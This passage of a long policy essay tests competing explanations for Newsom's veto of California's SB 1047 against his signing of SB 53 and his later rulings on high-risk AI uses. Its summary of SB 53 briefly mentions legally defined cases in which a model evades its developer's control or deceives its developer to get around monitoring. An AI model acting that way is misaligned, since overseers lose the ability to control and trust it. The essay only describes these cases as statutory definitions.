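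On a third reading, the industry reading, Newsom feared for California's AI companies and argued in terms of safety because it sounded better. This reading predicts that he would have vetoed the bill even without lobbying. At Dreamforce he said, "I want to maintain our dominance," though the Los Angeles Times also quotes him there on his "deep sense of responsibility" to deal with more extreme concerns. The union leader Lorena Gonzalez told the paper that his favourite word was "innovation". The month before the veto, he and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed an agreement to train students, educators and workers in AI, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025).

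People who bet on the bill seem to have believed Newsom's worry about the industry. On the day he warned of a "chilling effect", the bill's chances on the prediction market Polymarket fell from 46 to 20 percent. But thezvi found no major movement in the share prices of Nvidia and other large technology companies that day or on the first trading day after the veto, and concluded that SB 1047 could not have been a serious threat to the industry. This doesn't rule out the industry reading, which requires only that Newsom thought the bill was a serious threat.

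On the ambition reading, Newsom was positioning himself for a presidential run. Transformer combines this with the pressure reading, arguing that he could not risk alienating powerful donors before a campaign. Ambition is a separate explanation only where it would lead him to act against the industry's wishes. It would have led him to sign SB 1047 if he cared more about voters than donors, since the bill polled well. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that commissions polls, worked with Ball, who opposed the bill, to write a neutral question about it. Respondents favoured the bill by 62 percent to 25, and 68 percent of Democrats supported it. This partly answers doubts about the wording of earlier polls.

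Ambition could have led Newsom either to sign the bill or to veto it, so it explains little unless someone specifies whom he was trying to please. Ball suspected that Newsom timed the veto to coincide with a San Francisco 49ers football game so that fewer people would notice. This is a guess, and Newsom had only one more day to act.

Newsom could have had more than one of these motives. The most useful question is which one was decisive, meaning that without it he would have signed the bill.

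### Can a governor be lobbied and still mean what he says?

The policy and pressure readings are hard to separate because lobbying can work through persuasion as well as through threats and favours. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) describes two established theories of how lobbying influences legislators. In exchange theories, interest groups trade something valuable, usually campaign money, for votes. In persuasion theories, they change legislators' minds with information the legislators lack, although they also have a reason to mislead.

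The evidence that lobbying works by exchange is mixed. One of the most careful studies Hall and Deardorff cite found that farm groups won votes on a 1985 farm bill by giving only $180 more, which is a very low price for a vote. Persuasion does not easily explain why lobbyists spend most of their time with politicians who already agree with them. Hall and Deardorff therefore propose that lobbying is mainly a subsidy. Politicians have more goals than time or staff, so lobbyists give their allies research, political intelligence and labour, which helps them get more done on the issues they share. Hall and Deardorff do not claim that this replaces the other theories. Twenty years later, Serlin and You (2026) still found that a large body of evidence conflicts with the view of lobbying as a trade of favours.

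The subsidy theory fits a veto imperfectly because it is about work that takes effort, such as drafting bills and building coalitions, and Hall and Deardorff make an exception for voting. Signing or rejecting a bill is more like voting. But writing a justification takes staff time, and the California Chamber of Commerce had sent Newsom one he could adapt. The Nvidia agreement is closer to what Hall and Deardorff had in mind, since a company was helping him with a programme he already wanted, but it is not evidence that Nvidia asked for a veto.

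The two readings are hardest to separate if lobbyists persuaded Newsom that a model's size was a poor measure of its danger. His reasons would then be sincere, and the lobbying would also have worked. It is clearest to classify this case by what he believed when he vetoed the bill on 29 September. If he believed his stated reasons and they were decisive, the policy reading is correct, whoever gave him the idea and even if some of what they told him was false.

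Someone who accepts the law professor Lawrence Lessig's argument about political corruption can believe that Newsom was sincere and still think the industry had too much say. Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011) quotes the journalist Matt Yglesias on how Lessig uses the subsidy theory. Because moneyed interests can offer more help, politicians drift towards the parts of their own agendas that those interests share. "No one is bribed, but the political process is corrupted," Yglesias writes. Lessig later signed the letter that urged Newsom to approve SB 1047.

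A governor would have vetoed the bill whether lobbyists had persuaded or frightened him, and he could have sent the same letter in either case. His behaviour would differ only later, when his stated reasons called for something the industry opposed.

### Whom is a veto message for?

*Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) starts with a simple model in which the legislature knows exactly what the executive will accept. No vetoes occur in this model, because the legislature never sends a bill that will fail. A real veto therefore needs another explanation. Often the legislature has misjudged the executive, which would fit Wiener's complaint that the governor's office gave him no guidance.

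An executive can also veto strategically, rejecting a bill he prefers to no law so that the legislature will think he is hard to please and send him something better. According to adambrown.info's notes on Charles Cameron's *Veto Bargaining*, Congress made some concession in 80 percent of the bills it passed again after a presidential veto. If Wiener came back with a weaker bill and Newsom signed it, that would be ordinary bargaining and would fit any of the four readings. The particular concessions Newsom wanted would be more informative. A governor who meant what he wrote would want a better way of choosing which models to cover, whereas one protecting the industry would want lighter duties.

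Strategic vetoes are less useful at the end of a governor's term, when there is no later bill to improve. Newsom's choices in 2026, his last full year as governor, should reveal more about the laws he actually wanted, unless by then he cared more about his reputation among voters in other states.

*The politics of blame* (2001), by Groseclose and McCarty, presents another model, in which a legislature sends the executive a popular bill to make him look extreme to voters when he vetoes it. The model predicts that his approval will fall, and Groseclose and McCarty found that presidents' ratings did tend to drop after vetoes. The full model fits SB 1047 poorly, since Democrats controlled both the Legislature and the governorship and had little reason to embarrass Newsom.

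Newsom was also writing for voters, and it is safer to call a popular bill inadequate than to say it would be bad for business. He could have written the same letter as an honest explanation or as an excuse, so the letter alone is weak evidence either way. Scholars similarly disagree about whether the constitutional objections that early American presidents often raised in their veto messages were real.

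### How unusual was it for him to veto a bill?

Newsom vetoed just over 1,000 of the roughly 7,800 bills that reached his desk over eight years, or about 13 percent, according to KALW's *Newsom signs more than 1,000 bills as he ends his final term*. The rate was higher in 2024, at just under 16 percent (189 of 1,206 bills), according to Capitol Weekly. LAist's *Gavin Newsom vetoed 1 of every 5 bills in front of him* (2024) puts the rate at about 18 percent among the bills, including SB 1047, that he acted on after the Legislature had adjourned.

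These figures are normal for California but high for the country. *How Many Bills Historically Get to the Governor's Desk?* (Micheli, 2025) gives California's average veto rate over 42 years as 17.4 percent. The consultancy MultiState found that governors across the country rejected 4.4 percent of the bills they received in the 2025–26 sessions. Newsom also commonly rejected bills from his own party. By Capitol Weekly's percentages, Democrats wrote about 115 of the 123 bills he vetoed in 2025.

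A veto alone is not suspicious. Newsom vetoed more than a hundred bills in a typical year, and campaigns like the one against SB 1047 probably explain no more than a few of those vetoes. But the overall veto rate includes many minor bills, so it would be better to compare the rates for major bills that large companies opposed and major bills they accepted. These totals do not allow that comparison.

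The rate is also weak evidence about Newsom's character. In *Why Do Governors Issue Vetoes?*, Klarner and Karch (2008) studied 48 states from 1971 to 2002 and found that institutional factors explained vetoes better than individual ones.

His treatment of reintroduced bills is more useful evidence. When the Legislature sent him a nearly identical bill on labour disputes in state government, he vetoed it again and cited "the same concerns", according to KQED. CalMatters counted six bills in 2025 that he had vetoed before and vetoed again. If he really considered a size threshold a basic mistake, we would expect him to object to another bill that contained one.

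### Would he have signed a wider bill?

Zvi Mowshowitz proposed a test of Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 left out smaller models. If Newsom vetoed the bill because it covered too few models, a bill that covered more should have had a better chance of being signed. Mowshowitz thought a lower threshold, or none, would obviously have made a veto more likely. He concluded that narrowness could not have been the real reason and suggested concern for the industry, successful lobbying and presidential ambition instead.

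His prediction is almost certainly right, since far more people would have asked Newsom to veto a bill that reached start-ups and universities.

The best answer to the test is that a lower threshold would have covered more of the small, dangerous models Newsom said the bill missed, but would also have applied strict standards to many more harmless ones, worsening another flaw he described. He could therefore have opposed a lower threshold even if his concern about small models was sincere.

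A fairer test would be a bill that kept SB 1047's duties but applied them based on a model's measured dangers or its use in high-risk settings. If the policy reading is right, Newsom would have been more willing to sign that bill. Mowshowitz doesn't rule out this reading. He calls use-based regulation wrong rather than nonsensical and accepts that Newsom might have been honestly confused about it.

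A drawback of this defence is that it makes the complaint about small models a minor one. Newsom could have believed that small models were dangerous and that the public might feel too safe, but his real reason for the veto would have been that he objected to regulating models by size at all.

The reverse test keeps the size threshold and lightens the duties. If Newsom would have signed that bill, size was probably not the decisive problem. This test is the more useful of the two because the Legislature could run it by sending him a milder bill with a similar threshold.

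Transformer also argues that it made no sense for Newsom to want a broader law, because the Legislature was even less likely to pass one. But people can sincerely want laws that will not pass, so this is at most evidence that he was impractical. He also had a good deal of influence over what the Legislature would pass.

### Predictions for four later choices

The table sets out what each reading predicts if it describes the decisive motive. Several cells involve some judgement, especially under the ambition reading.

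| Later choice | Policy reading | Pressure reading | Industry reading | Ambition reading | Where predictions coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold in the next frontier bill | Wants criteria based on risk or use, and resists reliance on size | Accepts a size threshold if leading companies can live with the duties | Accepts a high threshold that spares start-ups, with light duties | Accepts any threshold in a law he can campaign on | Pressure, industry and ambition |
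| Bills on high-risk uses that the industry opposes | Signs those that are well drafted | Vetoes or weakens them | Vetoes those that are costly for California's AI companies, but may sign those that mainly bind other employers | Signs popular ones unless important donors object | Pressure and industry, for bills that are costly for AI companies |
| His response to his own experts | Follows their advice even where companies dislike it | Follows the parts companies accept | Follows the parts that do little harm to the industry | Follows the popular parts and publicises them | All four, where the advice is popular and companies accept it |
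| His response when evidence of danger and industry opinion both shift towards regulation | Supports stricter rules | Supports stricter rules | Supports stricter rules | Supports stricter rules | All four |

The last row cannot distinguish between the readings if one looks only at whether Newsom changed his position, but the size of the change and whether it came before or after the main companies changed theirs could help. If he supported a rule before they did, or went further than they wanted, that would support the policy reading. If he waited for them and went no further than they did, that would support the pressure and industry readings.

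The first row is a less clear test than it looks, because Newsom's experts thought compute might work as a first filter. Their view could have made even a sincere governor more willing to accept a size threshold. Accepting one would count against the policy reading only if the bill relied on size without the other measures his experts recommended, and he didn't explain why his old objection no longer applied.

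The second row is the hardest test of the policy reading, because Newsom's letter called for attention to high-risk uses and the industry often opposes rules on them. But a governor who wants such rules can still veto a badly written one, so his stated reason and any changes he requests are worth checking along with the veto.

The R Street Institute says that Newsom's 2026 executive order on AI companies that sell to the state abandons the principles of his veto message. If that is correct, he was inconsistent, but he could also have changed his mind. A reversal after eighteen months is weaker evidence of insincerity than one within weeks would be.

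### How much should each choice count?

Bayes's rule is a way to work out how far a new observation should change someone's beliefs. For two competing readings, it can take this form:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if the pressure reading is true ÷ its chance if the policy reading is true)

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that an observer thinks the two readings are equally likely, and Newsom then vetoes a bill on high-risk uses that the industry opposed. Suppose also that he would do this 60 percent of the time if the pressure reading were true and 30 percent of the time if the policy reading were true. The veto is twice as likely under the pressure reading, so the observer should raise their estimate of that reading from 50 percent to about 67 percent, which is a real change but far from proof.

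If he vetoes three such bills in one autumn, doubling the odds for each veto is valid only if, on each reading, one veto does not make the others more likely. In that case, the odds would be 8 to 1, or 89 percent.

Suppose instead that in one year out of five the state's budget is so bad that he vetoes every bill of this kind, whatever his view of the industry. In other years he vetoes each bill separately, with a chance of one in two on the pressure reading and one in eight on the policy reading. The overall chance that he vetoes any one bill is still 60 percent or 30 percent. The chance that he vetoes all three is:

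- on the pressure reading, 0.2 + 0.8 × (1/2)³ = 0.30
- on the policy reading, 0.2 + 0.8 × (1/8)³ ≈ 0.20

The odds are now only about 1.5 to 1 in favor of the pressure reading, which makes it 60 percent likely. Three vetoes are weaker evidence than one because, when all three bills fail together, the most likely explanation is the bad budget, which would have produced the same vetoes on either reading.

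According to CalMatters, Newsom used nearly identical wording in 2025 to reject four bills by state senator Anna Caballero, including proposals for tax credits and grants. The four vetoes probably reflect a single judgement about money rather than separate judgements on her ideas.

His choices on AI also share causes, including advisers, lobbyists and federal politics. The rows of the table overlap too. If he signed a frontier bill that followed his experts' report, his decision on the threshold and his response to the experts would largely be the same act, and it should count only once.

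## Did the frontier AI law he signed in 2025 meet his objections?

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Wiener also wrote this bill, which kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped most of the duties that went with it. It is therefore a fairly good test of whether Newsom would accept a milder bill with a similar threshold.

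### Whom SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), drops SB 1047's $100 million cost condition, so models will not gradually fall outside the law as chips get cheaper. It also counts operations from the developer's fine-tuning and other later training toward the threshold, a point SB 1047 had left unclear.

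Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Revenue is an even cruder measure of danger than training cost. A start-up with ample funding but little revenue could build one of the world's most powerful models and stay in the lighter tier. It would have to report serious incidents, but its public report could cover only basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

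### What developers have to do

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
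- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The framework has to address ten topics, including how the developer uses outside testers and protects unreleased model weights. The developer decides what to say about each, and could presumably write that it uses no outside testers, but it has to comply with whatever it publishes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis written just before the final votes, calls this "a very light-touch approach".

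A large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, and say how much outsiders took part in those assessments. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

All frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. SB 1047 would have given them 72 hours in every case.

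SB 53 also defines an incident more narrowly than SB 1047 did. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a developer would not have to report a theft by a foreign government if nobody had yet been hurt. SB 1047 would have required a report if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 does cover one kind of incident without any injury, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring and materially increases catastrophic risk.

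SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. These employees can report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. SB 1047 would also have protected contractors. SB 53's protection covers warnings about a frontier developer's smaller general-purpose models, and is the only binding part of the law that clearly applies to models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

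Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. SB 1047's limit for a first violation would have been about $10 million for a model just above its cost threshold. However, SB 53 is easier to enforce in one respect, because it allows civil penalties for failing to publish a required document. SB 1047 would have allowed them for breaking its safety rules only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat. SB 53's penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, so one that hid an incident would break the law without facing this fine.

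### What Wiener left out

SB 53 has no full shutdown requirement and no duty to take reasonable care. It does not forbid releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. It also leaves out the independent audits, the checks on cloud customers and the Board of Frontier Models. The law keeps CalCompute, though again only if the state pays for it.

Wiener said the law focused on transparency rather than liability, according to Fortune (2025). Developers may still face lawsuits under ordinary law, and Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* notes that published safety policies could help a court decide what counts as reasonable care. But the 2025 law does not give the attorney general the broad power to sue for damages that SB 1047 would have provided.

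The new bill changed most on shutdown, audits and liability, none of which Newsom had mentioned in his veto message. It changed much less on the subject he had complained about most.

### SB 53 and the veto message

The veto message made six main claims about SB 1047. The table compares how the two bills dealt with each.

| Newsom's claim in 2024 | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Does SB 53 answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
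| Cost and computing power are the wrong way to choose models | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | 10^26 operations, with most duties limited to developers with over $500 million in revenue | No |
| Small, specialised models may be as dangerous, so the public could feel falsely secure | Not covered, apart from some whistleblower protection | Not covered, apart from whistleblower protection for smaller general-purpose models | No |
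| The bill ignores high-risk settings, critical decisions and sensitive data | Duties did not depend on use | Developers list intended uses, but duties do not depend on them | No |
| Stringent standards apply to even basic functions | Safety protocol, audits and duty of care for the whole model | Published framework and reports for the whole model | Partly, because the standards are lighter |
| The bill lacks an empirical trajectory analysis | Passed before the Working Group existed | Draws on the Working Group's report | Mostly, if he meant a scientific review |
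| Rules must keep pace with the technology | An agency could change the compute thresholds | A department advises the Legislature on the definitions every year | Partly |

SB 53 is further from Newsom's position on specialised models than SB 1047 was. It covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general use, so it would exclude a biology model however much compute its developer used. SB 1047 would have covered such a model if it crossed both thresholds. The difference has had little practical effect so far, since no known biology model was trained with close to 10^26 operations.

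In the law Newsom signed in 2025, the Legislature put off dealing with small models. One of the law's formal findings, as reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), states that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Michael Cohen had made the same argument for signing SB 1047, which also left small models for later and which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

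Newsom's warning about a false sense of security applies to SB 53 as well as SB 1047. If people would relax because the state had regulated the largest models, they could also relax under SB 53, but they would have less reason to because it does less to make those models safe.

The law only partly meets Newsom's call for regulation that keeps pace with the technology. From 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It can propose replacing compute with a measure of capability, which no agency could have done under SB 1047. But the Legislature would have to pass another bill to make any of these changes, whereas SB 1047 would have let officials change the compute thresholds themselves.

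The department must also aim for definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before training begins. Developers can readily apply a compute threshold before training, but not a test of dangerous abilities. The law therefore leaves room for the kind of rule Newsom said he wanted, but it would be hard to write such a rule that meets these aims.

The threshold was no better a measure when Newsom signed the 2025 law than when he vetoed SB 1047. GPT-5's release the month before the signing had given him better evidence for his main objection.

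### Which of his experts' recommendations it followed

SB 53, the new law, follows the Working Group's recommendations most closely on transparency. It also combines mandatory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from the public, as the group recommended. Its whistleblower rules cover dangers that are not otherwise illegal, which the group also suggested.

The law departed from the group on outside scrutiny. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030. The Assembly committee said this requirement matched the group's emphasis on independent evaluation, but the Legislature removed it. The law also gives outside researchers no safe harbour and leaves out the contractors companies hire to test their models.

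The group had not wanted compute to be the only threshold. SB 53 adds a second one based on the developer's revenue, but the group had called that kind of measure generally undesirable. The law also has nothing like the European scientific panel the group had pointed to.

Li, Cuéllar and Chayes nevertheless welcomed SB 53. In the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), they said the act "moves us towards" the principles in their report. The praise was mild, but it gave Newsom a reasonable basis for saying he had followed their advice.

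### How Wiener negotiated it

Wiener wrote to Google, Meta, OpenAI and other large technology companies in July 2025 to ask for their views, according to a Project Liberty newsletter (2025). In late August he was still negotiating with industry opponents and trying to persuade Newsom, Bloomberg Government reported in *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025).

Politico's *Newsom suggests he will sign major California AI bill* (2025) says the 2025 bill followed consultations with both the industry and the administration, and Wiener thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation". By Wiener's account, the governor's office had not engaged with his office at all in 2024.

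The most important changes came in the last weeks of the session. According to the Assembly committee, legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Besides dropping the audits and the protection for contractors, they:

- raised the revenue line from $100 million to $500 million;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- took away the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covered;
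- excluded foundation models below the compute threshold.

The last change is the hardest to reconcile with the view that Newsom's objections were about policy. An earlier version of the bill covered some models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, as his veto message implied a good law should. Legislators removed that coverage to satisfy opponents while his staff were involved in the bill, and he signed the result.

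The Senate gave SB 53 its final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The vote announced for SB 1047 was 29 to 9, so very few of that bill's opponents in the Senate came to support SB 53, despite its milder duties.

### Where the companies stood

Anthropic was the first major developer to endorse SB 53, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. In its letter of support, which the Assembly committee quotes, the company contrasted the bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It also said the bill would formalise practices that it and many of its competitors already followed. Senator Scott Wiener's office similarly described SB 53 as a law that turned the companies' voluntary commitments into legal ones.

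OpenAI did not formally oppose SB 53, but it lobbied Newsom. In a letter dated 11 August, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), the company's chief global affairs officer asked him to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and had already committed to such an agreement, so it could have met most of California's requirements without doing anything new.

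SB 53 gives OpenAI much less than that. The Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal rule in place of California's incident reporting, but only if the federal rule is about as strict or stricter. Compliance with the European code does not count, and a company must publish its framework even if it has an agreement with the federal government. OpenAI still said it was "pleased" with this path towards consistency with federal rules, according to Tech Policy Press. A year later it was asking California to strengthen the law, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports.

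Meta called SB 53 "a positive step" after Newsom signed it, and Google, like the other large developers, did not publicly oppose it. But Gizmodo notes that the Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, both opposed the bill. The companies could therefore look cooperative while trade groups they helped to fund asked for a veto.

Andreessen Horowitz was quieter than in 2024. *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, an interview with the senator, reports that the firm published a blog post suggesting that some California bills might violate the constitutional rule against states unfairly limiting interstate commerce. After the signing, the firm's head of government affairs granted that SB 53 had "some thoughtful provisions" for start-ups. But Transformer reports that the firm and OpenAI's co-founder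 Greg Brockman were backing a new political fund to fight AI regulation, and that Meta had set up its own in California.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wrote a letter opposing the bill unless legislators amended it further. They argued mainly that the law should address "model risk, not developer size", because small companies could also build dangerous models. The Chamber had made a similar argument before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and he had used it in his veto message. This time the Chamber could also quote Newsom's own experts in support. The letter was not addressed to Newsom, but the committee's public analysis quoted it at length eighteen days before he signed the bill.

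The same groups wanted a 60-day period to correct violations without penalty and fewer reports on internal use. They got neither.

### What Newsom said about it

Newsom first signalled his support for SB 53 on 24 September, on stage with former president Bill Clinton in New York. He said a bill on his desk struck the right balance, and added, "We worked with industry, but we didn't submit to industry." He did not name the bill, and his office declined to identify it, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Gov. Newsom Endorses More Oversight of AI Sector* (2025). But he mentioned working with Fei-Fei Li, which suggested he meant SB 53.

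The second half of his sentence is largely true of the trade groups, whose remaining demands he ignored, and partly true of OpenAI, which got much less than it had asked him for in August. It is harder to assess for Google and Meta, which left it to their trade groups to oppose the bill publicly.

In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) called the experts' report "a roadmap to regulate frontier AI prudently and proactively" and said SB 53 built on it. In much of the letter, he urged the federal government to adopt national standards and asked the Legislature to align California's law with them while keeping its protections.

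Newsom's signing message did not mention SB 1047 or the compute threshold, or discuss small models or high-risk uses. He had called a size threshold the wrong approach, and could easily have added a sentence saying that it was acceptable in a transparency law or that his experts had changed his mind. A signing message does not have to explain an earlier veto, and politicians rarely draw attention to their own reversals. But because he gave no explanation, his defenders have to explain why he accepted the threshold.

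### Which reading the signature supports

On the policy reading, the best explanation is that a crude threshold does less damage when the duties are light. If the threshold of 10^26 operations had covered a harmless model under SB 1047, its developer would have had to pay for annual audits and risk lawsuits. Under SB 53, the developer mostly has to publish documents, many of which it was already publishing. Someone could therefore reasonably accept the threshold in SB 53 after finding it too inaccurate for SB 1047.

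This accounts for his complaint about basic functions, and the experts' report accounts for his complaint about evidence. Lighter duties do not account for his complaint about small models. They make it less harmful to cover a safe model by mistake, but they do nothing about a dangerous model that the law leaves out. If Newsom vetoed SB 1047 mainly because it missed such models, he had the same reason to veto SB 53, or at least to ask publicly for something better.

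On the pressure reading, Newsom would accept a size threshold once the leading companies found the duties acceptable, and he did. The late amendments mostly made the bill easier on developers but added some duties, such as a yearly review of the safety framework. The industry reading fits about as well, and it better explains the $500 million threshold, which spares the start-ups he had worried about at Dreamforce. The ambition reading fits too, because a governor with national ambitions could present the law as a model for the country, as Newsom did in his signing message.

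Newsom signed the 2025 law even though some trade groups wanted a veto, which counts somewhat against the view that industry pressure led him to veto SB 1047. Jim Steyer, the founder of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, had predicted trouble because Newsom "needs money from the tech industry", in a remark quoted by Transformer. But signing this law was less risky than signing SB 1047 would have been, since Anthropic supported it and no leading developer publicly opposed it.

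Newsom's signature is evidence against the strongest version of the policy reading, in which he objected above all to regulating models by size. It is weaker evidence against a version in which he objected to strict duties based on size. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 90 percent chance he would sign such a bill if the pressure reading is right. If the policy reading is right, the chance might be 50 percent, since his experts had accepted compute as a first filter. Someone who initially thought the two readings equally likely should then put the pressure reading at about 64 percent. The industry reading would gain about as much.

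The drafts exchanged by Wiener's office and the governor's would be much more informative. The policy reading would be considerably more plausible if Newsom's staff asked for criteria based on capability and then conceded the point, and less plausible if they asked for a higher revenue threshold and smaller fines.

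## Did he support rules for high-risk uses of AI?

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 ignored whether an AI system was used in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. This is the easiest of his objections to check against his conduct, because he had to decide on measures covering all three between 2024 and 2026. If he meant this objection, he should have supported the well-drafted measures even when companies opposed them.

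### How use-based regulation works

*SB 947* (2026), the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's analysis of a bill on automated decisions at work, describes HireVue software that scores job applicants on their tone of voice and choice of words in video interviews. A law based on how AI is used might require an employer to tell applicants about the scoring, check whether it marks down people with certain accents, and have a person review rejections. A debating club that used the same software to practise speeches would have none of these duties, and the size of the underlying model would make no difference in either case.

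California law already defines an "automated decision system" as a tool whose score, classification or recommendation assists or replaces a person's judgement and materially affects someone. The definition excludes spam filters and calculators. Legislators still have to choose which decisions to regulate and how heavily an employer must rely on the software before the rules apply. Much of Newsom's later disagreement with them was about those two choices.

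Rules on how AI is used are a good way to address unfair hiring, because employers know how they use the software and can change what they do. Such rules can address only some of the disasters SB 1047 was aimed at. If an electricity company lets an AI system run part of the grid, the state can regulate the company. But if thieves copy the weights of an unreleased model, it is already too late to protect the weights, even though nobody has yet put the model to a high-risk use. A model could also act against its instructions while its developer is still testing it, before there is any customer or use to regulate.

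Legislators could try to close these gaps by classifying a developer's own testing as a high-risk use, or by banning the use of AI to design weapons. Criminals would ignore the ban, so the state would have to make developers ensure that their models could not help them. Developers would then have to test each model for dangerous abilities regardless of how most customers used it, which is close to what SB 1047 required.

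Newsom could therefore have sincerely believed in regulating AI according to how it is used and still have had no replacement for SB 1047. His record on high-risk uses is evidence of what he believed, but it does not show that his approach would have prevented a catastrophe.

### The bills of 2024

In the veto message, Newsom presented the AI bills he had just signed as the right way to regulate. His office listed 18 that day, and half deal with fakes. Four concern sexual images, three concern election material, and two protect performers' voices and likenesses. Most of the rest cover topics such as training data, watermarks and AI in schools.

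Only a few of the AI bills Newsom signed concern the settings he named in the veto message. The closest match is SB 1120, which covers health insurers that use AI to decide whether a treatment is necessary. Insurers must base the decision on the patient's own clinical circumstances, and they may not let the software replace a health care provider's judgement. AB 3030 requires health care providers to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their clinical information. AB 1008 confirms that the state's privacy law covers personal information stored in AI systems.

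AB 2930, a broader bill on automated decisions, might have been the best test that year of Newsom's objection to SB 1047, but it died in the Legislature, so he never had to sign or veto it.

Newsom vetoed AB 2286, which would have required human operators in autonomous trucks, an obvious example of AI in a high-risk environment on public roads. Courthouse News reports that he had vetoed a similar bill the year before, and that this time he said the Department of Motor Vehicles had already created a framework for safe innovation. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog objects in *Newsom Touts Regulating Tech While Vetoing Bills Actually Regulating It* that the department's rules did not require a safety driver in heavy vehicles once companies put them into service.

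Consumer Watchdog lists vetoes of three more bills from that session, on collision reports from self-driving vehicles, children's data and browser privacy settings. TechNet, a trade group whose members include Meta, Apple, Google and Amazon, opposed all four bills, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed all except the one on collision reports. But Consumer Watchdog chose these examples to criticise Newsom and did not count the bills he signed over industry objections, such as the one on addictive social media feeds.

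### The letter to the privacy agency

The measure closest to what Newsom had asked for came from the California Privacy Protection Agency, not the Legislature. The agency, which enforces the state's privacy law, had drafted rules that would have required businesses to assess privacy risks and give people more control over how automated systems used their data. The rules covered critical decisions and sensitive data, regardless of the model's size.

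In April 2025, seven months after the veto, Newsom wrote to California's privacy agency, urging it to narrow its draft rules. He said the draft could "create significant unintended consequences and impose substantial costs", according to KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side*. Tech Policy Press' *Californians Deserve Better Than Newsom's DOGE But Better*, an article by critics of the letter, quotes the end of that sentence, where he said the costs threatened California's "enduring dominance in technological innovation". He had used similar words at Dreamforce.

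Industry had been pressing for the same thing. Two months earlier, 18 legislators had sent the agency a letter asking it to start again. The lead signer confirmed in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency's AI Rule* (2025) that the California Chamber of Commerce had drafted the letter.

The agency's board cut the rules back. LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules* reports that the agency's staff estimated businesses' first-year costs would fall from $834 million to $143 million, and 90 percent of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply. Supporters of the earlier draft feared that an employer could now escape the rules by saying its software only advised a human manager.

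Newsom did not cause all of this. On 4 April, the board had already told its staff to narrow the rules, and he later wrote that he was "pleased to learn" of that decision (quoted in National Law Review, 2025). But he also wrote that his office had been raising its concerns with the agency for a year, so he may have influenced the decision. In July, the Chamber still criticized the final rules and complained that the board had ignored the governor's suggestions (CalChamber, 2025).

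He made a respectable legal argument that the voters who approved the agency's creation in 2020 had not given it authority over AI in general. Still, a governor who wanted attention to high-risk uses could have asked the agency to keep strict rules for hiring and medicine and relax them for advertising. In the passages reporters quoted, he wrote about costs and the agency's mandate and did not distinguish between dangerous uses and harmless ones.

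### Two vetoes in October 2025

On 13 October 2025 Newsom vetoed two bills on high-risk uses of AI. One of them, SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", would have barred employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss workers. It also covered hiring, promotion and most other decisions at work, and in most cases employers would have had to tell workers before using the software.

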